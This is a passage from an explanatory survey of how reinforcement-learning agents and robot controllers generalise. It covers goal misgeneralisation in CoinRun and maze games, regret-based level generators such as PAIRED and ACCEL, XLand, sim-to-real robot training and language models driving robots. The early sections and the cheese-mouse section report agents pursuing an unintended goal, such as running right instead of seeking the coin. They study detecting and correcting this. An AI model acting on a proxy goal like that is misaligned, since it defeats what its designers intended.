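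To tell the two failures apart, the researchers compare two explanations of the agent's path τ. One is that the agent was pursuing some reward function R, and the other is that it was following some rule d that serves no particular goal. Each explanation gives the path a probability, averaged over the possible rewards or rules with prior weights η:

p_agent(τ) = Σ p(τ|R) η(R)

p_device(τ) = Σ p(τ|d) η(d)

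A low score counts as goal misgeneralisation if, on average, p_agent is higher than p_device. Langosco and colleagues tested this definition in a small grid world. One policy walked to the place where the goal had been in training, and the calculation gave a probability of more than 99.9% that it was pursuing a goal. The probability was only 7% for another policy, which had memorised a single route and got stuck when it started elsewhere. In more complex environments, the sums quickly become too large to compute.

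Even when an agent is clearly pursuing a goal, it can be hard to tell what the goal is. The CoinRun agents might have been running to the right or heading for the wall at the end of the level. When the researchers let agents pass through that wall, all 114 that reached it kept going, so "run right" describes their behavior better. In another game, agents earned rewards by opening chests, each of which used up a key. The agents had trained where keys were scarce, and when keys were plentiful, they went out of their way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless.

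### When training leaves the goal open

Some tests have no clearly wrong answer. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose colour over shape, going to the gem 89% of the time. Its training was consistent with either goal, just as the data in Bellot and colleagues' medical example fitted two causal models equally well.

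Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied such choices on a larger scale. They trained 108 agents to find objects of a particular colour and shape in mazes, most of them in two stages with a different object in each. They then offered every agent 276 pairs of objects, some with a colour or shape that no agent had trained on. Shape usually influenced the agents' choices more than colour did, the opposite of the earlier result, so a designer cannot assume that either feature will generally matter more.

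The agents' choices were still orderly. Scores assigned to each object for a given agent correctly predict which of two objects that agent will reach more often in 90% of pairs not used to calculate the scores. Goals from the first stage of training also continued to influence agents after the second. Brown and Young fitted a simple model of how training shapes these preferences only to agents with one stage of training, then used it to predict the preferences of agents with two. This suggests that designers may be able to forecast how an agent will resolve an ambiguity they have noticed. The evidence comes from one type of network, with a single training run for each agent.

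### Who chooses the change

The results depend heavily on what the experimenter changes. Image-based agents looked fragile under Blüml and colleagues' 15 alterations, fairly robust under Derstroff and colleagues' ten, and fragile again when the picture moved. Nobody can draw a random sample from all possible changes to a game, so these percentages don't estimate how often agents fail when a game changes.

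Some changes are also unfair. Delfosse and colleagues warn that an alteration can change a game's objective, which makes scores hard to compare. For example, their software can turn bonuses into penalties, and nothing in training would have taught an agent to avoid a bonus.

In 2018, CoinRun agents solved 98% of unseen levels, but the coin was at the right end of every one, so the test could not distinguish agents that looked for the coin from agents that ran right. The agents with an unlimited supply of levels trained on about two million, all with the coin in that same place. Moving the coin in 2% of training levels is a simple remedy, but the designer has to think of it first.

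## Training on generated worlds

Researchers can have a program search for useful training levels instead of relying on a designer to think of changes such as moving the coin in CoinRun. The designer still decides what can vary, such as where walls and goals may go, and the program selects the levels the agent practises on. *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) named this approach unsupervised environment design.

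The simplest program picks levels at random, as in domain randomisation. Dennis and colleagues show the weakness of this with a grid in which an agent looks for a goal and sees only nearby cells. A program that scatters blocks at random produces mostly open rooms with some clutter, and almost never a maze. A program rewarded whenever the agent scores badly can instead make levels impossible by walling the goal in completely, which teaches the agent nothing.

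### A builder and two players

PAIRED, a method proposed by Dennis and colleagues, trains three neural networks together. The builder makes levels, the protagonist is the agent that the designer wants to use, and the antagonist is a second agent that plays the same levels. In each round, the builder places the starting point, then the goal, then the blocks one at a time. Both agents play the finished level several times. The program then estimates the protagonist's regret by subtracting the protagonist's average score from the antagonist's best score. The builder and the antagonist receive this difference as their reward, while the protagonist loses the same amount.

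Suppose an agent scores 100 points minus one per step if it reaches the goal and zero if it fails, and each agent gets three attempts. The table shows the reward that PAIRED's builder and a purely hostile builder would each receive for four invented levels. The hostile builder's reward is the negative of the protagonist's average score.

| Level | Antagonist's scores | Protagonist's scores | PAIRED builder | Hostile builder |
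|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open room | 95, 95, 93 | 95, 93, 94 | 1 | −94 |
| Wall with one gap | 0, 90, 88 | 0, 0, 0 | 90 | 0 |
| Winding corridor | 0, 0, 70 | 0, 0, 0 | 70 | 0 |
| Sealed goal | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |

PAIRED's builder gets its highest reward from the wall with one gap, so it learns to build more levels like that one. The wall gives a higher reward than the corridor because the antagonist solves it in fewer steps, so the builder favours the easiest levels that the protagonist still fails. Once the protagonist averages 85 points at the wall, the builder's reward for that level is only 5, and the corridor becomes the better choice. The levels therefore become harder as the protagonist improves. A sealed goal gives the builder no reward because the antagonist can't reach it either. For the hostile builder, the wall, the corridor and the sealed goal are equally good at first,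 but once the protagonist learns to solve the wall and the corridor, only the sealed goal gives as high a reward as before.

The accuracy of the regret estimate depends on how skilled the antagonist is. If neither agent has ever solved a difficult maze, the builder gets no reward for it, just as it gets none for a maze whose goal is sealed off, even though the protagonist's true regret in the difficult maze is large.

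Dennis and colleagues prove that the protagonist ends up with a minimax-regret policy if training reaches an equilibrium, where neither the protagonist nor the builder and antagonist acting as a team could gain by changing strategy. At that equilibrium, the protagonist succeeds in every solvable level, provided that some policy can do so and that success and failure differ clearly enough in reward. They do not prove that training reaches an equilibrium, and they note that learning with several agents may not.

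They tested the trained agents on mazes that people had designed, with ten attempts for each of five training runs.

| Training levels | Labyrinth solved | Maze solved |
|---|---|---|
| PAIRED | 40% | 18% |
| Hostile builder | 10% | 0% |
| Random | 0% | 0% |

PAIRED's level builder had no description of a maze, but an agent trained on its levels could sometimes solve one. Dennis and colleagues attribute this to the agent's narrow view, since a corridor in one of those levels looks much like a corridor in a maze from a few cells away. The agent still failed more often than it succeeded, and the test mazes contained only a start, a goal and blocks, the same parts available to the builder.

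The same contrast appeared with a simulated one-legged robot, where the builder applied force to the robot's joints instead of placing blocks. The researchers limited the force at first. After they removed the limit, a hostile builder reduced the robot's reward to zero for the rest of training, while PAIRED's builder kept the task possible.

### Replaying and editing levels

A builder is hard to train because it gets one reward for a long series of placements. Choosing among ready-made levels is easier. *Prioritized Level Replay* (PLR; Jiang, Grefenstette and Rocktäschel, 2020) returns the agent to levels from which it still seems to have something to learn, judged by how wrong its predictions of its own rewards were. Combined with an earlier technique, PLR raised scores on unseen Procgen levels by more than 76% over a standard baseline.

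*Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* (2021) analyzes a method that generates random levels, estimates the agent's regret on each and stores the levels with the highest estimates. In the original version, the agent trains on both new and stored levels. The paper proves that an agent that trains only on the stored levels, and plays the new ones just so that its regret can be estimated, follows a minimax-regret policy at equilibrium.

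Random search becomes less useful as levels grow, because a random arrangement of many blocks is rarely a good maze. *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* (Parker-Holder, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) therefore introduced ACCEL, a method that builds levels gradually from empty rooms. ACCEL randomly adds or removes a few blocks in levels where the agent's estimated regret is high, and keeps an edited level if the agent's estimated regret there is high enough. This works if a small edit usually changes regret only slightly. Edited versions of one maze can look the same from the start but require different routes, so the agent cannot succeed by memorising one.

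Parker-Holder and colleagues then tested the agents on mazes of 51 by 51 cells, about ten times the size of the training levels. Agents trained with ACCEL solved 53% of them and agents trained with PLR solved 25%, while the other methods failed. The successful agents roughly followed the rule of keeping to the left-hand wall, which works in any maze of this type, however large. Varied training had taught them a general rule that nobody had programmed and that worked well beyond the training range, though it would be of little use if the walls moved.

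### What regret estimates measure

A program can calculate regret exactly only if it knows the best possible score on each level, so PLR and ACCEL use estimates. Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024), in *No Regrets*, examined two common ones in a simulation of a robot that has to reach a goal without hitting obstacles. One of these, called MaxMC, is

(1/T) Σ (R_max − V(o_t))

where R_max is the highest return the agent has ever had on the level, V(o_t) is the return it predicts from what it observes at step t, and T is the number of steps.

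These scores can favor the wrong level. Suppose success earns 1 point and the agent, which sees only part of the level, always predicts a return of about 0.6. A level it always solves then scores about 0.4, although its regret there is zero. A solvable level it has always failed scores about −0.6, although its regret there is 1. The program would replay the first level and drop the second.

Rutherford and colleagues found a weaker version of this pattern. They collected 2,500 levels, with the agent's success rates spread evenly from 0% to 100%. MaxMC rose slightly with the success rate, and neither estimate reliably identified the levels the agent solved only some of the time. The agent therefore spent much of its training on levels it had already mastered. They suspect poor predictions of return were the cause.

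Their alternative ranks each level by its "learnability", p(1 − p), where p is the agent's success rate on the level. A level the agent solves half the time scores 0.25, one it solves nine times in ten scores 0.09, and one it always or never solves scores zero. By default, the program tries 5,000 random levels, keeps the 1,000 with the highest scores, and draws half of the training levels from them for the next 50 updates before searching again.

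To compare the methods, the researchers generated 10,000 solvable levels, found the ones on which each agent did worst, and ran it again on those, because some of the first failures would have been bad luck. With a single robot, all the methods had similar average success across all levels, but agents trained for learnability did better on their worst levels than agents trained with the usual regret estimates. With several robots, agents trained with the regret methods did no better than agents trained on random levels.

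Choosing levels by regret produced agents about as good as those trained for learnability when the researchers gave the program the agent's true failure rate and only solvable levels. When they included unsolvable levels, the same score worked badly because the program kept choosing them. The learnability score applies only to tasks that end in success or failure, and the researchers tested it only in deterministic environments.

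Even exact regret can be a poor guide to what an agent should practise. Suppose a goal is behind one of two identical doors and the agent has time to open only one. Its regret will average 50 points whatever it does. If its regret is 30 points on a maze it could learn to solve, a builder that selects environments with the highest regret will keep choosing the doors over the maze. Beukman, Coward and colleagues (2024), in *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design*, showed that learning does stall in this way. Their refined version keeps the worst-case guarantee while continuing to reduce regret in other environments.

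### Finding levels that expose a wrong goal

Regret could also help with agents that learn the wrong goal. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) considers a mouse that earns 1 point for finding cheese, which is nearly always in the top left corner of a maze. If the cheese is elsewhere in 1% of training levels, a mouse that always runs to the corner loses at most 0.01 points on average. Training is never perfect, and if it stops within 0.01 points of the best average score, the mouse may have learned only to run to the corner.

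A builder that seeks out high-regret levels can instead fill the training set with ones where the cheese has moved. The mouse's regret on those levels is close to 1, so it can't ignore them. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that a policy within ε of the minimax-regret optimum is also within ε of the best average return under any mixture of levels the builder could have made. The proof assumes the policy can see the whole level, but they give a similar bound for policies that can't.

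The researchers tested this in three small games. In the second, the cheese usually sits on a dish, and in the third, the mouse uses keys to open chests. With random training levels, the mouse learned the right goal in the first and third games only if about 10% of the levels distinguished it from the wrong one. In the dish game, about 1% of such levels was enough. PLR and ACCEL both succeeded with 1% in the first game. When the researchers gave ACCEL the exact regret, it succeeded in all three games with every nonzero share of these levels they tried, down to one in 100,000.

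With an ordinary regret estimate, training with ACCEL did worse than training on random levels in the game with keys. The estimate took the mouse's best score so far as the highest possible score. Levels that revealed the wrong goal had few chests, so the mouse rarely did well on them by chance, and the estimate of regret there was too low. The learnability score might fail for a similar reason, because a mouse that never finds the moved cheese has a success rate of zero on those levels, which would give them a learnability score of zero. Abdel Sadek and colleagues note that nobody had studied choosing levels by learnability as a remedy for wrong goals.

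If the cheese is in the corner of every level, the program has no levels to select where it is elsewhere. ACCEL could still solve the problem, but only when its edits could move the cheese. The designer must therefore let the cheese's position vary and make sure the reward is correct wherever the cheese ends up, but she does not have to suspect that the mouse is heading for the corner. This partly answers Lehman and colleagues' complaint that a designer has to guess which variations will matter, since she can leave that to the builder as long as she has listed those variations.

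### XLand and the adaptive agent

*Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues at DeepMind, 2021) introduced XLand, a simulated three-dimensional world for up to three players. A program lays out floors and ramps, scatters objects and gives each player a goal. The objects come in four shapes and three colours. Goals combine simple relations, such as being near something, seeing it, holding it or having it on a particular floor. In hide and seek, for example, one player's goal is to see the opponent and the other's is not to be seen.

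Stooke and colleagues calculate that these few parts allow more than 10¹⁶ layouts on a nine-by-nine grid of tiles and more than 10³⁷ different two-player games. Their agent trained on about 700,000 games.

Training on a fixed distribution of tasks did not work, so the program adjusted the tasks to the agent. For each proposed task, it ran the agent ten times and a random player ten times. It accepted the task only if the agent seldom scored very high, the agent nearly always beat the random player, and the random player did badly. The thresholds for these tests differed between agents and changed during training. Over five generations, new agents first learned to imitate the best agent of the previous generation and then improved on it.

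The researchers tested the final agent on 11,746 tasks kept out of training. It earned some reward in 95% of them, including every task in which people could. This measure is lenient, because an agent only has to satisfy the goal for one of the 900 steps. In nine tasks out of ten, the final agent scored at least 82% as much as the best combination of trained agents for that game. An agent from the second generation earned some reward in 91% of the tasks, but the score it reached in nine tasks out of ten was only 23% of the best combination's.

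People had also written 42 tasks by hand, many of them unlike anything the generator was likely to produce. On these tasks, the agent satisfied its goal for an average of 585 of the 900 steps. In a version of capture the flag that it had never played, the agent carried the opponent's cube back to its own base. On some new tasks, it did well only after about half an hour of further training, so those results are not zero-shot transfer.

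DeepMind designed its next agent, AdA, to improve over repeated attempts at an unfamiliar task. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023) compares it with human players on 30 hand-written tasks it had not trained on. Both improved with practice, and AdA's scores rose at least as steeply as people's on most tasks. AdA improved on more than 80% of the task set. Extra attempts did not help on the rest, but it is unclear from this figure alone whether AdA was failing those tasks or had already done as well as it could.

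### Learning, or recognising the task

AdA was trained by meta-learning, or practice on many tasks, and Lehman and colleagues doubt that this teaches an agent to learn in general. They say that when the best possible agent produced by typical meta-learning meets a task it can't yet identify, it would take the actions that best reveal which kind of task it is and then carry out a solution it had already worked out, so it would never have to solve a new kind of problem.

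Suppose a household robot has trained in thousands of kitchens where the light switch is by the door, behind the fridge or under a cupboard. In a new kitchen, it will try these three places in the most efficient order, which will look like intelligent exploration. If the light is controlled by clapping, the robot will search all three places and then have nothing left to try, because its training never rewarded it for trying anything else.

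Much of what XLand's agent did fits this description. Stooke and colleagues observed that it often experimented until it recognised that it was in a rewarding state, then stopped. Capture the flag was a new game for the agent, but its goal of having cubes on a certain floor used relations the agent had practised many times. The comparison between AdA and people is also less equal than it looks, because AdA had practised on a vast number of tasks in the same kind of world, while the human players relied mostly on what they had learned outside it.

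The objection does not make the results trivial. If one known kind can include 10³⁷ games, an agent that recognises only known kinds can still do many things its designers never specifically planned. Lehman and colleagues accept that such training has produced impressive results, and dispute only whether it extends to variations that nobody built in. Researchers could test this by giving XLand's agent a gadget that was in no training task, such as one that makes two objects swap places. If the agent worked out what the gadget did and used it to reach its goal, it would have done more than identify a familiar task.

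Large language models can often learn a new task from a few examples in a prompt. Lehman and colleagues treat this as a form of meta-learning that emerged without anyone setting up a distribution of tasks for it. But a defender of the objection can attribute this, like other successes of language models, to broad training data.

### Can a generator leave its designers' space?

Some researchers have tried to build generators that, like biological evolution, keep producing new kinds of problem. The best known is POET, from 2019. Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley, who both later criticised reinforcement learning for ignoring unforeseen situations, helped create it. POET keeps a population of obstacle courses, each paired with a two-legged walker. It alters the courses to make new ones, discards those that are too easy or too hard, and sometimes moves a walker to another course. It produces many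 specialists instead of one general policy, which makes it closer to diversify-and-filter than PAIRED or ACCEL are. But POET's designers chose by hand the range of scores that makes a course worth keeping.

POET describes its courses with five numbers, for features such as the height of stumps, the width of pits and the roughness of the ground. It gives a bonus for novelty, but a new course can only be a new combination of these numbers. Parker-Holder and colleagues used ACCEL to train a single walker on courses described by the same five numbers, none of which contained stairs, and then tested it on separate obstacles.

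| Test course | In training courses? | ACCEL | PLR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stumps | Yes | 44% | 4% |
| Pits | Yes | 61% | 20% |
| Rough ground | Yes | 73% | 23% |
| Stairs | No | 12% | 2% |

The figures are the percentages of attempts in which the walker succeeded. Stairs may be harder than the other obstacles, so their novelty may not explain the whole drop. ACCEL's walker succeeded on stairs six times as often as PLR's, so it did learn something that helped there. But neither program could have generated stairs, however long it ran. In other experiments, Parker-Holder and colleagues used courses described by eight numbers, some of which were for stairs.

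XLand's generator has the same limitation on a larger scale. As the agent improved, the program automatically moved towards stronger opponents and more competitive games, but it never added a fifth shape or a new relation. Lehman and colleagues conclude that open-ended methods have helped policies cope with unfamiliar situations only in limited ways, and not with qualitatively new kinds of variation. They add that most of this work uses short episodes and few agents.

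Adding more environments of a familiar kind may also help less and less. Gains diminished in *Agent-World*, perhaps because the later environments added little that was new, or because the test tasks did not require anything more.

A generator that writes code is less restricted than one that sets five numbers. Lehman and colleagues suggest asking a language model to think of rare but realistic situations and then edit the training environment's code to include them. By January 2025 some researchers had begun to do this, though more to extend what agents can do than to prepare them for surprises. A language model could add stairs to POET's courses even if no one had defined a parameter for them. It could also move the coin in CoinRun, or put a trailer loaded with traffic lights in front of a simulated car.

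This means the designer no longer has to think of each variation herself. Lehman and colleagues still classify it as anticipate-and-train, because the agent practises on situations that the language model has predicted. The simulator must also represent the new situation, and the model must write a correct reward for it. A model trained before shared electric scooters appeared might well have combined a child's scooter with an electric motor, and a car that practised on the result would have been better prepared for real ones. The model would have been less likely to predict that riders would leave scooters lying across the road, or to work out how a car should respond.

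## Robots trained in simulation and used in the world

A simulated robot can differ from the real one even in a situation the designer has modelled carefully. OpenAI's researchers sent the same series of commands to a real robot hand and its simulated copy, and the joints moved in visibly different ways. In *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019) traced part of the difference to the fingers. The lower part of a real finger bent before the tip, as in a human hand, while both parts of the simulated finger bent by about the same amount.

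The researchers corrected the fingers, but other differences between the simulation and the real robot are harder to remove. Friction changes as surfaces wear or get dirty. Commands reach the motors after a short delay, and slack in the mechanism lets a motor turn slightly before the joint moves. Sensor readings contain noise. Contact is especially difficult because a simulator has to approximate what happens when solid objects press against each other, and the 26 outer pieces of a Rubik's cube do so constantly. The first simulated cube jammed too easily, so they bevelled the edges of every piece by about 1.4 mm.

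A network can fit the simulator closely and still be useless outside it. One of OpenAI's networks learned to estimate a cube's orientation from simulated camera images that always had the same lighting and colours. Its average error was 4° in simulation and 129° with real cameras, which is about what random guessing would give. When the researchers varied the lighting, colours and camera positions in the simulated images, the error rose to 6.5° in simulation but fell to 7.8° with real cameras.

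### Randomising the simulator

This is domain randomisation. Let λ stand for all the simulator's adjustable settings, and let P be the distribution from which the program draws them. Training looks for the policy π that maximises

J(π) = E over λ ~ P of [ return(π, λ) ]

where return(π, λ) is the policy's expected return in a simulator with settings λ. P is often uniform, with a lower and an upper limit for each setting.

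Randomizing simulation conditions over a wide range can make a policy overly cautious. Suppose a walking robot has a fast gait that earns 10 points, except on surfaces with a friction coefficient below 0.3, where the robot falls and loses 50. A slow gait earns 6 points everywhere. If the simulator draws friction uniformly from 0.28 to 1, the fast gait averages 8.3 points and the policy uses it. If the designer widens the range to 0.1 to 1 for safety, the fast gait averages −3.3 points. A policy that cannot sense friction will then walk slowly everywhere, even on dry concrete.

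In automatic domain randomisation, a method from OpenAI, a program chooses the range of values for each simulator setting. Training starts with a single environment based on measurements of the real hand. The program repeatedly picks one setting, fixes it at its current upper or lower limit, draws the other settings at random and records how well the policy does. Once it has enough results for that limit, it moves the limit outwards by a fixed step if their average is above a high threshold, or back if the average is below a low one. The ranges therefore widen only as the policy's performance improves.

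By the end of training, simulated gravity varied from 6 to 14 m/s², a far wider range than a real robot hand would encounter, and the cube's width varied from 49 to 66 mm. Akkaya and colleagues proposed that a network cannot memorise a separate solution for so many environments, so it has to learn to adjust to whichever one it is in.

They tested the policies on two tasks. In one, the hand turned a block to a series of requested orientations until it dropped the block, ran out of time or reached 50 orientations. In the other, it had to make 43 moves to scramble a Rubik's cube fully, which is as hard as solving it. The table gives the average number of successful moves, and each figure for the real hand is an average over ten trials.

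| How the limits were set | Block, simulated | Block, real | Cube, real | Cube fully scrambled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By hand, two weeks' training | 42.5 | 2.7 | 1.8 | 0% |
| Automatically, two weeks' training | 40.5 | 13.3 | 3.8 | 0% |
| Automatically, longest training | 46.7 | 32.0 | 26.8 | 20% |

The first two policies had the same amount of training and did about equally well with the simulated block, so nobody could have told from their simulated scores that one would do far worse on the real hand. The third policy also had more computing power, so wider ranges may not explain all of its advantage. Its cube results also depended on sensors inside the cube. When it relied on cameras to read the cube's faces, it averaged 12.8 moves and never completed the scramble.

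Small changes to a machine can also undo a successful transfer. A policy from OpenAI's earlier work had averaged 18.8 turns of the block, but it averaged 4.0 when the researchers ran it again after modifying the hand and its surroundings.

### Learning the settings from experience

The cube policy used its memory to adapt. In 10,000 simulated trials, it took about 5.6 seconds to flip the cube for the first time and eventually about 4 seconds per flip. When the researchers erased its memory partway through, it slowed down and then sped up again. They also trained a small separate network to predict from the policy's memory whether the cube was larger or smaller than average. The predictions were near chance at the start of a trial and more than 80% correct later. For the cube's weight, which matters less to this task, accuracy reached only 50–60%.

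This policy learned what to remember through reinforcement learning alone. Engineers who build walking robots often use a more direct method called privileged learning, which trains a teacher and then a student. The teacher is a policy trained in simulation with information that a real robot lacks, such as the exact friction of the ground. The student learns to copy the teacher using only current and recent readings from the robot's own sensors. *Learning-based legged locomotion; state of the art and future perspectives* (2024) explains that this avoids the slow process of using reinforcement learning to train a complex policy from scratch on long sensor histories.

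Joonho Lee and colleagues first applied the method to walking robots in *Learning Quadrupedal Locomotion over Challenging Terrain* (2020). Their robot, ANYmal, is a four-legged Swiss machine about the size of a large dog. According to *Reinforcement Learning For Quadrupedal Locomotion* (2024), the teacher knew which feet were touching the ground, the forces on them and the shape of the terrain. One network compressed this hidden information x into a short list of numbers z, and the teacher used z together with the ordinary sensor readings o to choose an action a:

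z = encoder(x), a = π(o, z)

The student has to estimate z from recent sensor readings. It is trained to match both z and the teacher's action. Because z contains whatever information helps the teacher walk, it need not include a separate number for friction.

The four-legged robot ANYmal trained on rigid simulated ground, but the real robot also walked without cameras through mud, snow, rubble, thick vegetation and running water. *Learning robust perceptive locomotion for quadrupedal robots in the wild* (2022) describes a later version that also sensed the terrain ahead. It was trained with the help of a teacher policy that was given perfect information about randomly generated ground.

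Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2021) used a similar method, Rapid Motor Adaptation (*RMA*), on a smaller four-legged robot, the Unitree A1. They kept the teacher's walking policy and trained only a second network, the adaptation module, to estimate z. The robot was trained entirely in simulation, without stairs, vegetation or sinking ground. In real-world trials, it never failed on sand, mud, tall grass or a dirt pile, and it succeeded in 80% of trials on piles of cement and pebbles and in 70% on steps along a hiking trail.

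### A step onto oil

As an example with invented numbers, suppose such a robot walks from concrete onto a sheet of oily plastic. Its policy chooses an action 100 times a second, and its adaptation module updates z ten times a second from the last half-second of readings. In a normal stride, each foot on the ground carries 60 newtons and pushes backwards with 30. Concrete with a friction coefficient of 0.8 can resist up to 48 newtons (0.8 × 60), so the foot holds. The oily plastic has a coefficient of 0.2 and can resist only 12 newtons, so the foot slips.

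When the first foot lands on the oil, z still describes concrete, so the policy pushes with 30 newtons and the foot slides. The leg swings back faster than it would have on concrete, and the body tips. The body's tilt is one of the policy's ordinary inputs, so within a few hundredths of a second the policy moves the other legs to catch the robot, without yet needing any information about the oil.

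A tenth of a second after the slip begins, the module updates z. Only 10 of the 50 readings it uses come from the slide, but they resemble readings from slippery surfaces in training, so z begins to shift. After half a second, all 50 readings come from the oil. The policy now makes the robot take shorter steps and push with 10 newtons, which the plastic can resist. The networks have not changed. When the robot reaches concrete again, z shifts back and the strides lengthen.

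This works only if the robot survives the first half-second and the oil's friction is within the range the module was trained on. If the coefficient were 0.02, lower than any in training, friction would hold the foot against only 1.2 newtons and the module would have to extrapolate. A designer can also include other hidden conditions. *PA-LOCO* (2024), for example, mentions a system that treats motor failures as hidden information during training, so that the policy learns to recognise them.

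### Correcting for predicted error

A robot with a weak motor and one with a stiff joint can need the same correction. Kumar, Ha and Liu (2021), in *Error-Aware Policy Learning*, therefore trained a policy to use a prediction of how its movements would go wrong, without identifying the cause. They hoped to rely less on choosing the right ranges of simulation parameters for training.

They first train the policy in one reference simulator. In any other environment, it takes three steps before each movement:

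1. It proposes the action a that it would take in the reference simulator.
2. A second network predicts the error e, the difference between where this action would lead in the reference simulator and where it will lead here.
3. The policy receives e as an extra input and chooses a corrected action â.

In symbols, with s for the robot's state and μ for settings that an engineer can measure, such as mass,

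a = π(s, μ, 0), e = E(s, a, μ), â = π(s, μ, e)

The second network learns from comparisons between two simulators, one with the reference settings and one with different settings. A program starts both from the same state, runs them for five steps and records how much their final states differ.

The main application was a motorised hip brace that helps a person recover from a push. The researchers simulated 15 people of different builds, trained the brace on ten and tested it on the other five. Those five could withstand a wider range of pushes with this brace than with one trained by domain randomisation. In four other tasks, such as hopping and walking on four legs, the test settings were outside the training ranges. Error-aware policies earned 60% to 116% more reward than policies trained by domain randomisation. They also earned 12% to 77% more than policies that received the settings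 as an input, perhaps because those policies had never learned how to respond to unfamiliar settings. All the tests took place in simulation.

The error network has an important weakness on oil. Its inputs are the present state, the proposed action and the measurable settings, but not the friction or the recent past. So when a foot lands on oil, the network predicts the same error as it would on concrete, if everything else is equal. Kumar, Ha and Liu suggest adding a history of states to the inputs, which would let the network use evidence of a slip, much as the adaptation module does.

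### Robot foundation models

Each of the policies described so far controls one kind of machine doing one kind of task. Many developers now build robot foundation models, large networks trained on many tasks and sometimes on several kinds of robot. These models typically turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. Simulation is only one source of their training data. At the company Physical Intelligence, a person steers a robot through a task hundreds of times and the model learns from the recordings, according to an interview in Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*.

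*Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, November 2026) introduced Google DeepMind's latest model of this type. Infobae's *Google prueba robot humanoide en fábricas de Mercedes-Benz* (2026) describes a pilot on working production lines in Hungary and Germany. A humanoid robot took metal brackets from bins of loose parts and arranged them in trays in the order each car required. It succeeded 96% of the time. The chief executive of Apptronik, which makes the robot, said the models had improved greatly after a few weeks of extra training and had lost very little performance in the factory.

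Because of those weeks of training, the pilot is good evidence of transfer to a planned workplace but weak evidence of transfer to unexpected situations. The engineers knew which parts and trays the robot would handle. UA.News' *Google DeepMind unveils Gemini Robotics 2.5 for robots* reports Parada's view that developers must choose between the highest accuracy in specific situations and the ability to do a broad range of tasks.

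DeepMind also tested robots with obstacles or people nearby. Checking the robot's reasoning as it acted raised the rate of safely completed tasks by 33% with obstacles and 43% with people. To prepare robots for new objects and scenes, the company used the language model Gemini 4 Argon to generate thousands of simulated trials from one filmed scene, as Infobae's *Robots de Google hacen más de 200 tareas* (2026) explains. This resembles domain randomisation, except that a language model helps produce the variations.

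Other developers rely entirely on simulated training. In March 2026, Ai2, an American research institute, announced models that moved from simulation to real robots without further training or manually collected data. Ranjay Krishna, who leads the team, said that most groups try to close the gap between simulation and reality with more real data, while his had bet on far more varied simulated rooms, objects and camera conditions. The Letter Two's *Ai2 Rethinks Robotics Training With a Simulation-First Approach to Physical AI* (2026) quotes him as saying that the challenge is now to design better virtual worlds. *Genie Sim 3.0* (2026) offers more than 10,000 hours of simulated data covering over 200 tasks, and found that such data could replace real data "under controlled conditions", though a family kitchen is less controlled.

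### Language models in control

General-purpose language models can now control robots without any robot-specific training. In a simulated test by Nvidia, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed 74.8% of manipulation tasks, while π0.5, a foundation model from Physical Intelligence, completed 28.0%. unwire.hk's *OpenAI 解散機械人團隊 GPT-6 Astra 模擬成功率 74.8% 勝專用模型 51%* (2026) also reports that the best specialised model on the test's public leaderboard completed 51.0%. Each of Astra's successes cost about $36 in computing fees. A cheaper way of running Astra completed 66.3% of the tasks but took almost 19 seconds per decision, which is far too slow to keep a robot from falling on oily plastic.

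In a harder test, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis had nine language models control a simulated humanoid that had to walk and use both hands. For each of ten tasks, a model had five practice episodes and could keep only the notes and code it wrote. It was then tested on that task in ten scenes with new rooms, lighting, layouts and task details. The firm's *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) reports that the best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes, ahead of Claude Fable 5.2 with 43.

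Results varied widely between tasks. In every navigation episode, every model walked the robot to its goal without disturbing a package. But in 90 attempts the nine models put only five dishes in the dishwasher, and none got any laundry into the washing machine. According to Laurente-Ticong, in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark*, every model that moved a box onto a shelf did so by squeezing it between the robot's palms instead of gripping it. In a separate test, seven of the nine models broke a dish at least once, even though the researchers had told them it was fragile.

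The models' success also depended on a separate controller that kept the robot balanced. A language model may identify a wet floor as slippery, but the controller has to keep the robot upright when it slips. Understanding Robots' *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* quotes a researcher who considers Astra too slow to react to sudden changes.

RoboDojo is a set of 42 simulated tasks. Some require precise movement, and others require general knowledge, such as arranging number tiles to form the largest possible number. Astra did well on the general-knowledge tasks but poorly on the precision tasks. The strongest specialised models were more precise but could not handle changes in meaning. Understanding Robots' *Why testing robot models is even harder than testing LLMs* points out that Astra, which briefly ranked first, might not have done so if the benchmark had included a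 few more precision tasks.

Long jobs are harder still. In Robots' Last Exam, published in November 2026, nine language models tried 16 complete jobs, such as preparing a drink in a café. Báo Mới's *AI vẫn bất lực khi điều khiển robot* reports that none finished any of the 16 when they had to control a simulated robot's body. Claude Fable 5.2 finished five when it controlled free-floating grippers instead. It also completed 46 of 80 short tasks that started from a prepared position. If each step succeeded at that rate, a job with five independent steps would succeed about 6% of the time.

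Real homes contain clutter that no test designer has arranged. In *HomeBody*, Huh, Gu and colleagues (2026) put a humanoid in a kitchen it had not seen or been trained in and let GPT Astra direct it. In one demonstration, the robot gathered up coffee bags and threw away cartons of spoiled milk and juice. In another, it fetched medicine from out of view after a person said they had forgotten it. Astra interpreted the requests and used ready-made skills for navigating, picking things up and opening drawers. Such a system can handle an unanticipated request if those skills are enough to carry it out. Two demonstrations are too few to establish how often it would succeed in other homes.

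### Things missing from the simulator

OpenAI's researchers put a rubber glove on the robot hand, tied some of its fingers together, covered it with a blanket and poked the cube with a pen and a toy giraffe. They had not trained the policy for any of these conditions. They recorded no success rates, but the policy still completed several turns and flips of the cube in each one.

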